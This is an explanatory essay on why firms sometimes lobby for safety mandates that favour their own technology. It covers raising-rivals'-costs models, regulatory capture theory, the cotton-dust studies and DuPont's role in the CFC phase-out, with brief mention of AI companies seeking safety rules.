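# Firms That Lobby for Safety Mandates Favoring Their Own Technology

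## How a safety rule can profit a firm that must obey it

A safety mandate legally requires every firm in a market to meet a safety standard or install a safety technology. Firms usually oppose such mandates because compliance costs money, but some ask for them. Makers of chemicals, appliances, gasoline and power tools have pressed governments for rules that suited a technology they sold, had patented, or could supply more cheaply than their competitors. Economists have modeled the practice since the early 1980s.

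Lipton and Harris (2007), in *In Turnaround, Industries Seek U.S. Regulations*, reported that American makers of toys, all-terrain vehicles, cigarette lighters and other goods were asking for federal rules, some after years of resistance. AI companies have since made similar requests. In September 2026 OpenAI, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements on itself and its closest rivals. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, listed common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane wanted to exempt startups and small developers, and wrote that the rules should not entrench incumbents or become a policy on open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to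 run or alter). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarked that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

A mandate's sponsor is a firm that asks for the mandate and stands to profit from it. That profit often comes from a safety advantage, the ability to meet a safety standard sooner or at lower cost than rivals. Because the rule limits rivals, some of the profit may be rent, which is profit above what the firm would earn in open competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when a firm or an industry steers rules or regulators toward its own interest and away from the public's.

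Whether a firm profits from a safety rule depends largely on how the rule is written. A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the method open, as a ceiling on a power plant's sulfur emissions does. A design standard names the technology or method that firms must use. The economist Bruce Yandle gives the example of Congress once requiring every new coal-fired plant to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur from smoke, even where the plant could have met clean-air goals by burning low-sulfur coal. Yandle points out in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors* (2008) that a firm bears no added cost when its existing practice is imposed on everyone else.

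### Four kinds of sponsor

The most familiar supporter of a stricter rule is a firm that can comply more cheaply than its rivals. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, describes how the appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy rules, which annoyed its competitor Maytag. A firm can also gain this advantage without research, by changing what it sells. In the 1980s Chrysler favored a higher fuel-economy standard, which General Motors and Ford generally opposed, because Chrysler had already dropped much of its range of large cars.

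A ban, by contrast, creates a market for whatever replaces the banned product. DuPont had long been a very large seller of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Smaller manufacturers had entered the business and prices were falling. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes and supported the limits in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased CFCs out. Puller cites some analysts who thought DuPont was trading a crowded market for one that few others could enter.

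A company that supplies a required part is outside the regulated market. A scrubber maker, for example, sells to power companies rather than competing with them, and a mandate makes their optional purchase compulsory. But the power companies pay for the scrubbers, so the maker risks alienating its own customers if it lobbies for a mandate they oppose.

A patent holder can profit without making anything, by charging royalties on a method that the law requires others to use. In 1991, the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner-burning gasoline fairly cheaply, but did not mention its pending patents. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with those patents, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed. Unocal also refined gasoline, so the royalty earned it income and raised its competitors' costs.

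### Raising rivals' costs

These sponsors gain largely because their competitors' costs rise, except for the pure parts supplier and the patent holder that makes no product of its own. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs," and it can be profitable even if the firm's own costs also rise. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak credit Steven Salop and David Scheffman with the first formal model of it.

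Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive competitors out and hopes to recover the losses afterward. A firm that raises its rivals' costs profits sooner, even if they stay in business, because they quickly cut output and the price or the firm's market share rises. It doesn't need large reserves of cash. The cost increase is also often hard to reverse, which makes the threat credible. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it.

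One model has a dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves the demand that remains after the fringe has sold its output. If the fringe's costs rise, the fringe supplies less at any given price, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same quantity. Raising the fringe's costs is profitable for the dominant firm if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does. The more easily buyers can do without the product, the less the price can rise, and in the extreme case it does not rise at all.

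### A two-firm example

The arithmetic is easiest to see with two firms that make the same product. Let the market price be P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output, and let firm i have a constant cost of c_i per unit and firm j a cost of c_j. Each firm chooses how much to make while taking the other's output as given, an assumption that economists call Cournot competition. Firm i maximizes (P − c_i)q_i, which requires a − 2bq_i − bq_j − c_i = 0. Solving that equation together with the matching one for firm j gives:

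- output: q_i = (a − 2c_i + c_j) / 3b
- price: P = (a + c_i + c_j) / 3
- profit: (a − 2c_i + c_j)² / 9b

In this example, a = 100, b = 1 and both firms have a unit cost of 40 before the mandate. The mandate adds 4 to the sponsor's unit cost and 12 to the rival's. Consumer surplus in the table is the value buyers place on their purchases minus what they pay.

| | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
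|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's unit cost | 40 | 44 |
| Rival's unit cost | 40 | 52 |
| Price | 60 | 65.3 |
| Sponsor's output | 20 | 21.3 |
| Rival's output | 20 | 13.3 |
| Sponsor's profit | 400 | 455 |
| Rival's profit | 400 | 178 |
| Consumer surplus | 800 | 601 |

The sponsor's cost per unit rises by 4, but the price rises by 5.3, so it earns more on each unit. It also sells slightly more units, and its total profit rises by about 55.

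The general condition follows from the profit formula. Suppose the rule raises the sponsor's unit cost by d_s and the rival's by d_r, and both firms stay in the market. The sponsor's profit then rises only if a − 2c_i + c_j rises, that is, if −2d_s + d_r is positive. **The rival's cost must rise by more than twice as much as the sponsor's.** The price goes up by a third of each firm's cost increase, so the sponsor recovers a third of its own increase from buyers. To gain, it needs the price rise caused by its rival's increase to more than cover the other two thirds.

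A sponsor therefore does not necessarily profit from a mandate just because it can comply at lower cost than its rival. If the mandate added 4 to the sponsor's cost and 8 to the rival's, the sponsor would earn exactly 400, as before. If it added 4 to both, each firm's profit would fall to about 348. In Yandle's case, the sponsor already does what the rule demands, and an increase of 12 for the rival alone would lift the sponsor's profit to 576. American makers of all-terrain vehicles were close to that position in 2007. Low-priced Chinese imports were taking their market share without meeting the industry's voluntary standards, so making the standards compulsory would have put most of the new cost on the imports.

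The factor of two is specific to this kind of competition. If the firms instead undercut each other on price, both earn nothing while their costs are equal. After the mandate, the sponsor can sell at just under 52, the rival's cost, and take the whole market for a profit of about 384, so any cost advantage is enough to make the mandate profitable. Salop and Scheffman also describe the opposite case, in which a rule raises every firm's costs equally and the whole industry still profits. This requires barriers to entry, buyers who will not easily do without the product, and a rule that adds more to the cost of the last units made than to the cost of the average unit. The third condition matters because the cost of the last units determines the price, while the average increase determines how much firms spend on compliance.

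### The sponsor's gain and the public's

In the example, the rival loses about 222, consumers lose about 199 and the sponsor gains about 55, for a combined loss of about 366. Compliance costs account for about 245 of that. The other 121 is the value lost because firms no longer make 5.3 units that buyers valued above the 40 they cost to produce before the rule.

The rule is therefore worth having only if it prevents harm worth more than 366. Suppose each of the 40 units originally sold did damage of 10 to people who neither made nor bought it, and the mandate ended all of that damage. It would prevent harm of 400 and leave society better off. If the damage were 5 a unit, the mandate would prevent only 200 and leave society worse off. The sponsor earns 455 in both cases, so we cannot judge from its profit whether the rule is good.

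Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, made the same point about regulation in general, that one rule can raise both consumers' welfare and the rents of a group of producers. They found that if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in monopoly profit, an observer can safely drop the hypothesis that firms in the industry sought it for rent. That would still not prove that the rule serves the public.

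Their paper also shows why a sponsor may fail to get its rule. They treat lobbying like an auction, in which those who would gain bid for the rule and those who would lose bid against it. The sponsor in the example would spend at most 55 to obtain the mandate, and the rival up to 222 to stop it. If regulators follow the higher bid, only rules that raise the industry's total profit pass, and this one would lower it from 800 to 633. The sponsor could still win if its opponents were too scattered to organize, each hoping that the others would pay for the fight. It could also ally with groups that want the rule for moral rather than financial reasons, a kind of coalition Yandle calls "bootleggers and Baptists."

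### What the example leaves out

The two firms in the example have the market to themselves, and a price of 65 would ordinarily attract newcomers. Keeping them out can be worth more to a sponsor than weakening an existing competitor, and it is also cheaper. A firm that has already built its plant will fight hard to keep it earning, whereas one that has yet to invest has less to lose, so Salop and colleagues call excluding entrants the "better buy." Ryan's (2012) study of cement makers suggests how large the effect can be. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) recounts that amendments to environmental law changed the cost of entering the industry. An analysis that ignored this would have counted the established firms as losers, when they gained from the reduced competition.

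The example also treats compliance as a cost per unit, but much of the cost is fixed. A testing laboratory or a legal department costs about the same however much a firm sells. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes this argument about AI, where large companies can more easily bear such costs and may lobby for safety standards that raise barriers to entry. In the original example, where two firms each earn 400, a fixed compliance cost of 450 would leave each with a loss of 50. If one firm left the market, the other would earn a monopoly profit of 900, or 450 after compliance, which is more than the 400 it earned before the rule. A fixed cost can therefore favor a firm with no technical advantage, if it can outlast its competitor.

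Patents increase the sponsor's gain. If 8 of the rival's extra 12 were a royalty paid to the sponsor, the sponsor would collect another 107 or so and earn about 562. Society's loss would fall by the same amount, because a royalty moves money from one firm to another without using up labor or materials.

Buyers in the example place no value on safety, but in many markets they do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that can charge higher fees for a safer model because the businesses that build on it bear costs when the model fails. If the mandated feature made the product worth 10 more to every buyer, the price in the example would rise to 68.7, and consumers would still be better off than before the rule, with a surplus of about 854. But a firm whose customers pay for safety may prefer to be the only one that offers it, which would give it less reason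 to want a mandate.

Concerns about liability and reputation can lead a firm to ask for a rule that doesn't put its rivals at a disadvantage. Several of the federal rules that Lipton and Harris described barred consumers' lawsuits and overrode stricter state laws. After California and Oregon required antifreeze to contain a bitter additive, meant to keep children and pets from drinking it, manufacturers stopped opposing a federal requirement. The version they proposed protected them from claims over the new formula. Large spinach growers came to support mandatory standards after contaminated spinach from a single 50-acre farm sickened nearly 200 people and led to the destruction of almost the entire national crop. A grower loses sales when a competitor's carelessness causes such an outbreak, so a rule that binds its competitors protects its own sales.

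### Three views of the practice

Observers disagree about which of these possibilities is typical. One view is that firms seek safety mandates mainly as protection from competition, while others make the moral case. A second is that a self-interested firm can help pass a rule the public needs, one that might have failed without a rich and well-informed backer. Both views can be true of the same mandate. Their proponents disagree about how much harm the rule prevents, whether a cheaper or more open rule would have prevented as much, and whether the government would have acted without the sponsor. A third view is that sponsors are uncommon, and that firms with safer technology seldom ask for mandates. One reason is the ratchet effect, in which a firm hides or delays a safety improvement because showing it would bring a stricter standard. Puller's model includes both this effect and the opposing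 gain from raising rivals' costs. Observers dispute how often firms with a safety advantage stay silent, which is hard to count because a firm that never lobbies leaves little evidence of what it could have asked for.

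## The view that firms seek safety rules mainly to protect themselves

Public-choice economists assume that people mostly pursue their own interests in politics, as they do in markets. Many therefore expect a safety mandate to protect the firms that support it, whatever its stated purpose. George Stigler gave the classic statement of this view in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He regarded rules that burden an industry as exceptions, but thought the same theory could explain them. Stigler had earlier studied electric utilities with Claire Friedland and found no evidence that regulation lowered consumers' prices (ProMarket, 2022).

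### What industries want from the state

Stigler started from the fact that only the state can lawfully coerce people. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He thought most industries would rather have limits on entry than cash, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new entrant.

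Voters rarely stop such arrangements because a quota costs each voter too little to be worth studying. The industry, however, has a large stake and can offer a political party money and votes.

Stigler's main statistical test examined limits on truck weight, which every state had by the early 1930s. Heavy trucks did damage roads, but trucks were also taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks competed less with trains because the average rail haul was longer. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad between them. A truck wears out the road equally in both cases, so road damage cannot explain the difference.

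The pattern across states is weaker evidence. In a chapter on Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that sparsely populated states would have longer rail hauls and fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Stigler also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust."

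### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle came to a similar view while working in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Transportation and other agencies. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes the kind of waste he expected to correct. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. He assumed that regulators made such choices because they didn't understand economics, and that he could teach them.

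He found that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics. He also found that companies did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some of their representatives feared he and his colleagues would get rid of the rules.

Yandle concluded that regulators were minimizing their own costs rather than society's. A simple rule for everyone gives an official fewer chances to make mistakes than many separate decisions would, and it is easier to enforce and appears fair. Legislators are likely to be unhappy with an official who forgets the industries and workers in their districts. Those industries and workers want protection from competition, new technology and losses. A carefully written rule can protect them while the public believes it serves only the public interest.

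His example was a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the law on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

Yandle did not expect such arrangements to last forever. A new technology, a population shift or an unexpected change in costs can make a protective rule worthless to the firms behind it. Voters may also learn that the rule costs them more than it gives them. He thought microwave and satellite links had made the rules protecting AT&T's telephone monopoly worthless to the company, because they opened more profitable businesses that regulation barred it from entering.

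In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle made the stronger claim that durable social regulation, including environmental and safety rules, needs both groups, because neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone. The Baptists justify the rule in public and later watch over its enforcement, while the bootleggers pay some of the political costs out of their expected profits.

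Yandle also argued that bootleggers care mostly about a rule's details. They would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition rather than less drinking. Similarly, a firm that already uses a technology, or holds the patent on it, will want a design standard, since a performance standard would let its rivals look for something cheaper. Yandle sees signs of bootleggers' influence in design standards, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and exemptions for existing plants.

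One of Yandle's cases is the northern spotted owl. To protect the bird, courts and regulators in the early 1990s closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own, but lumber prices soared and its quarterly profit rose 81 percent to $86.6 million. Yandle, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the company employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own.

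Yandle called his theory a footnote to the work of Stigler and Sam Peltzman. In 1976, Peltzman revised Stigler's account, arguing that regulators balance the demands of several groups, so no industry gets everything it wants. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes a later essay in which Peltzman pointed out that even rules that improve health or safety can reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed because of the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

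The contemporary economist Adam Smith and Yandle expanded the theory in a 2014 book and applied it to newer laws, including Dodd-Frank and President Obama's health-care reform. According to Dwight Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, voters had no part in the 1983 article. In the book, they are mainly people whom bootleggers deceive by exploiting their moral sympathies and their lack of incentive to study the details. Smith and Yandle also wrote that moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries are "like a sailboat without a breeze."

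### Did cotton mills gain from the cotton-dust standard?

An economist can always choose cases that fit the theory, so several researchers looked for evidence that regulated firms had profited. Their best-known case is cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis in textile workers. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limits on the dust, so mills had to install better ventilation and replace much of their old equipment.

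Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, suggested that efficient mills could nevertheless come out ahead, because the standard would raise their rivals' costs by more than their own. They tested the idea with share prices, because investors who expect a rule to raise a firm's profits will pay more for its shares. An event study of this kind first estimates how a share normally moves with the whole market. It then calculates the abnormal return, which is the part of the share's movement that the market doesn't explain:

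abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share normally responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. A positive abnormal return when a rule arrives suggests that investors expect the firm to gain from it.

Maloney and McCormick used monthly returns for 14 textile firms over twelve months around 1980, the year the standard took effect. They found positive abnormal returns for both cotton firms and makers of synthetic fibers. They also studied a federal policy against "significant deterioration" of air that was still clean, which made it harder to build new copper smelters than to keep running old ones, and found that the owners of existing smelters gained too. That result is striking because copper producers had the highest pollution-control costs, relative to value added, in a ranking of industries in the magazine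 *Regulation* (1983).

*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) re-examined the cotton case using daily stock returns around 17 events in the standard's history. No single event moved share prices enough to be statistically significant. Together, the events suggested that investors expected the standard to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected. The best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, and larger firms did no better than smaller ones.

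The second study is more convincing because daily returns around many events isolate the effect of the standard better than a full year of monthly returns, which reflects everything else that happened to the 14 textile firms that year. The 23 percent figure is uncertain, and the results also allow for a negligible loss, but they show no sign of a gain. This fits the conduct of the industry's trade association, the American Textile Manufacturers Institute, which fought the standard up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981 (Environmental Law Reporter 1981). It is unlikely to have done so if most of its members had expected to profit, although a few might have.

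*Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 rather than share prices. Textile firms that survived the whole period earned more revenue relative to their assets and costs after 1981 than before, and large firms improved more than small ones. The number of small textile-mill companies in the study's database fell from 81 to 46, and the number of large ones from 21 to 16. But foreign competition was also closing old mills in those years, and in clothing manufacture large firms disappeared about as fast as small ones. The researchers acknowledged that they could not properly test whether the before-and-after differences were statistically significant.

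Viscusi's *Cotton dust regulation* (1985) suggests a way to reconcile the conflicting evidence. He found that the cotton dust standard improved workers' health about as much as expected and cost much less than predicted. By then, the larger firms had a vested interest in keeping it. A mill that has already paid for new machinery gains nothing from a repeal that would let its competitors keep running old machines. Firms can therefore fight a rule when the government proposes it and defend it a few years later.

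### Which firms gained from workplace and environmental rules?

*Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas 1985; journal version 1987) examined most of American manufacturing. It separated a rule's direct effect, the cost of complying, from its indirect effect, the advantage a firm gains when the rule hurts its competitors more. This advantage can arise because compliance costs some firms more than others, or because officials enforce the rule more strictly against some firms.

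They expected three kinds of firm to benefit. Large firms can spread the cost of compliance over more output. Unionized firms often had safer plants already, so the rules forced non-union competitors to catch up. Firms in the Northeast and Midwest, the "Frostbelt," benefited because the EPA set stricter limits for new plants and for plants in areas with clean air, both of which were more common in the South and West. OSHA also inspected small, non-union and southern workplaces more intensively.

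Bartel and Thomas used industry data for 1974 to 1978, with 606 observations for wages and 582 for profits. They measured the burden of regulation by OSHA's fines for safety violations and by the cost of running pollution controls. In simplified form, their model was:

profit = constant + R × (a₁ + a₂·size + a₃·union + a₄·Frostbelt) + other factors

R is the burden of regulation. The theory implies that a₁ is negative, because compliance costs money, and that the other three coefficients are positive. The table shows the estimated effect of additional regulation on an industry's return on assets. Each row varies one characteristic and holds the other two at their averages.

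| Characteristic of the industry | At zero | At the average | At the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average plant size | −0.146 | −0.033 | −0.056 |
| Share of workers with union contracts | −0.193 | −0.033 | +0.131 |
| Share of jobs in the Frostbelt | −0.128 | −0.033 | +0.078 |

Regulation reduced profit in the average industry but raised it where unions were strong or where most jobs were in the Frostbelt. The estimated coefficients imply that an otherwise average industry gained only if unions covered more than about 54 percent of its workers, while average coverage was 44 percent. The effect of regulation on the return on assets differed by 12.8 percent between the least and most unionized industries. The corresponding difference by location was 8.7 percent. Regulation also raised wages in Frostbelt industries relative to others by up to 5.4 percent.

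Plant size had much less effect on profit. The advantage of larger plants stopped growing at about 205 workers, and even industries with the largest plants lost money on balance. This counts against the common claim that regulation favors big business, at least in manufacturing in the 1970s. Bartel and Thomas suggested that either workers had taken the gains as higher wages or the profit data were poor, and they trusted their wage results more.

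Their evidence also has limits that matter for safety mandates in particular. They had figures for whole industries, so they inferred transfers between firms rather than observing them. They left out fines for breaking health standards, such as the cotton dust standard, and had no data on who had lobbied for the rules.

### A beneficiary is not a motive

That last gap affects all of these studies. Almost any rule costs some firms more than others, and with enough firms in a market, an economist looking back will usually find one that gained, though the gain may be accidental. Weyerhaeuser's higher earnings after the owl restrictions don't show that it caused the restrictions. Its search for owls on other people's land is better evidence because it is something the company did.

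Yandle's experience in 1976 is also better evidence, since he met people who wanted to keep costly rules. An economist with experience in several later administrations reports something similar in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). Companies that favor less regulation often resist the repeal of particular rules. But, as the cotton mills show, a firm may defend a rule it never wanted, because it has already paid to comply.

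A defender of Stigler can reply that motives matter little. If rules last when powerful firms gain from them and disappear when those firms don't, the theory explains which rules we have, even if the firms gained by luck. This is a reasonable defense of a theory about which rules survive, but it doesn't support the claim that firms seek safety mandates mainly to protect themselves, because that claim is about intent.

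### Voters and sincere belief

Lee objects that the theory neglects voters. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people lose nothing by voting out of anger or moral conviction, and politicians respond to those feelings even when no firm stands to profit. His example is laws against "price gouging" after natural disasters. Local merchants might like a law that discourages outsiders from bringing in goods to sell at high prices, but it would also hold down their own prices. Lee thinks politicians pass such laws because voters detest price gougers and would punish anyone who defended them.

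Officials may have convictions too. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that some people enter public service because they believe in an agency's mission, and that their conduct can look like regulatory capture. An agency that inspects established firms less often than newcomers may be favoring the established firms, or it may have learned that those firms obey the rules. Carrigan and Coglianese also defend Stigler, noting that he described a general tendency and never claimed that every industry gets what it wants.

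### A profitable rule may still be a good one

A rule that a firm sought for profit may still be worth having. In the two-firm example, the sponsor earned the same whether the rule prevented great harm or little. Carrigan and Coglianese criticize Stigler for assuming that private and public interests conflict. Bartel and Thomas acknowledged that their case for calling the rules predatory was incomplete because they had not weighed the benefits against the costs, though they cited other studies that had found the benefits to be small.

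IZA World of Labor's more recent *Environmental regulations and business decisions* concludes that the benefits of environmental rules, chiefly lives saved and illnesses avoided, appear much larger than the costs of compliance. By contrast, Viscusi estimated that the cotton-dust standard cost far more than its health benefits were worth, and that other methods could have protected workers about as well for much less.

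### What would count against the theory

Critics also complain that nothing could refute the theory. Its defenders can say that an industry that supports a rule expects to profit from it, and that when an industry fights a rule and loses, as the textile makers did, some of its members or another industry must have gained. Bartel and Thomas's explanations for the weak effect of plant size may be correct, but they were offered after the result was known, so they cannot count as support for the theory.

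The history of regulation raises the same difficulty. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, two industries that Stigler had cited as examples of regulation protecting firms from new competitors. Around the same time, Congress and federal agencies imposed many environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. Yandle attributed airline deregulation to higher energy prices, new aircraft and shifts in population, which had made the old rules less valuable to the airlines. That may be right, but a theory that allows so many causes of change rules out very little unless someone specifies those causes in advance.

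Yandle's 1999 claim that a lasting rule needs both groups is easier to refute. A lasting safety rule that no firm expected to profit from would be a counterexample, and the price-gouging laws that Lee discusses may be one outside safety. If a counterexample holds, the claim would have to be weakened to say that such coalitions are common, which is more plausible but harder to test.

A fair test would identify the likely winners before the lobbying begins, from their costs, patents and existing equipment. Several findings would then count against the view that firms mainly seek protection:

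- The firms with the most to gain usually stay silent or oppose the rule.
- Sponsors ask for performance standards that their rivals can easily meet, or give up their patents, when they could have had a design standard.
- Sponsors' shares don't rise relative to their rivals' when a rule unexpectedly passes.
- Sponsors go on supporting a rule after their advantage has disappeared and they could cheaply stop complying.

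The claim is about what firms mainly do, so no single case could settle it. Researchers would have to count cases across many proposed rules, including those that failed, because studies of enacted rules leave out the firms that asked for protection and didn't get it.

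## The view that a firm's self-interest can carry a rule the public needs

Some writers accept that firms support safety mandates for profit and think governments should use that motive. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, note that a rule rarely affects every firm in an industry equally, so some firms usually stand to gain. They advise regulators and environmentalists to find the likely winners and ally with them, forming what they call coalitions of "the green and the greedy." Yandle used the same kind of coalition to explain why wasteful rules last, but Maxwell and Briscoe recommend it and suggest it could help replace other dangerous chemicals, such as persistent pesticides.

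Supporters of this view cite DuPont's part in the phase-out of CFCs. The Montreal Protocol has halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), so few people doubt that the rule was worthwhile. People disagree about whether DuPont's interest in selling substitutes helped bring it about, or whether the company gave way to science and the law and then adapted.

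### DuPont's resistance, 1974 to 1985

DuPont sold CFCs, which were cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable, under the name Freon. By the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

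DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results of a research program, to which chemical companies contributed $3 million to $5 million. It also warned that CFC-related industries added $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. U.S. federal agencies banned CFC propellants in 1978, but most European governments did not, so DuPont's competitors there, such as Britain's ICI, kept selling them. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market. The loss left their factories with spare capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price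 of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit the remaining uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chiefly refrigeration, foams and solvents. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The pressure to regulate soon eased, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation.

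DuPont also gave up looking for substitutes for CFCs. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that the company had spent some $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) says the industry ended such programs around 1981 because it expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs remained on sale.

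### From a cap to a phase-out, 1985 to 1990

In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. Atmospheric scientists had predicted gradual thinning over many decades, and at first they could not explain such a large loss. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modeled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

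That September DuPont supported an international limit. Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division, said in the company's published statement that he still saw no immediate hazard but thought it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" while research continued. He added that substitutes could reach the market in volume within about five years, given incentives that neither customers nor regulators had yet provided.

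The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went further than DuPont had asked for. It required industrial countries to cut production and imports of the main CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer could not escape the limits by moving to one of them. DuPont supported the treaty, which it preferred to a faster phase-out under American law alone.

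In February 1988, three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. On March 4 its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, writing that the scientific evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. On March 15 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, and it later set the turn of the century as its target.

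Governments caught up over the next two years. The head of the EPA first called for a complete phase-out in September 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). The treaty's members agreed in London in June 1990 to end production by 2000. They also set up a fund to help developing countries but refused those countries' request for compulsory licenses to the new technology, a refusal that suited DuPont.

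### Why a phase-out could pay

Maxwell and Briscoe's commercial argument starts with the fact that CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs, had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont had to give its large customers discounts. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. They were attractive because few competitors could make them, not because of the higher price itself, since they also cost more to make. Each one required difficult chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plant, and the large producers planned to specialize in different compounds, which would limit competition further. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers who shared the benefit.

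Buyers had little reason to resist, because the refrigerant is a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. CFCs sold for roughly 70 cents a pound in 1990. If a refrigerator held a pound, a substitute at 5 to 10 times the price would have added about $3 to $6 to its cost. Manufacturers worried more about supply, and about existing machines that could run only on CFCs. Salop and Scheffman described a similar case, in which a whole industry gains from a costly rule because its buyers will not easily do without the product.

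The small CFC producers lost out. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) reports that the owners of the three smallest American producers had all sold them by 1989. One of the three, Pennwalt, had tried to compete in the market for substitutes.

The treaty also offered producers a way to profit that didn't depend on substitutes. A limit on output raises the price of each pound that firms may still sell, and firms that receive their quotas free keep the increase. In August 1988 the EPA estimated that CFC makers could earn an extra $7.2 billion this way, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Steed replied that DuPont expected no windfall.

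These profits were small compared with the benefit to the public. The EPA expected the treaty to cost up to $40 billion over a century and to prevent 3.7 million deaths from skin cancer by 2075, or roughly $11,000 per death prevented. Even if the estimate of lives saved was ten times too high, the treaty would still have saved lives cheaply.

### Did DuPont have a substitute ready?

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects the popular story that DuPont had secretly solved the technical problem and then had the American government push a treaty that would ruin its European competitors. In a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he traces the story to a 1993 article whose authors had interviewed ICI executives and believed them. Maxwell had co-written an article on the British response in the same journal that year. In the 1997 paper's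 weaker version, European producers suspected a breakthrough, while DuPont relied on its research skills and the limited progress it had made in the 1970s.

According to Parson, DuPont reported in 1979 that several substitutes were possible in principle but would need ten years of work. It told the EPA the same thing in 1986, having done no research in between. American producers were willing to accept a freeze on emissions but protested loudly against a 50 percent cut. The important advances came from early 1988 onward, after governments had committed themselves.

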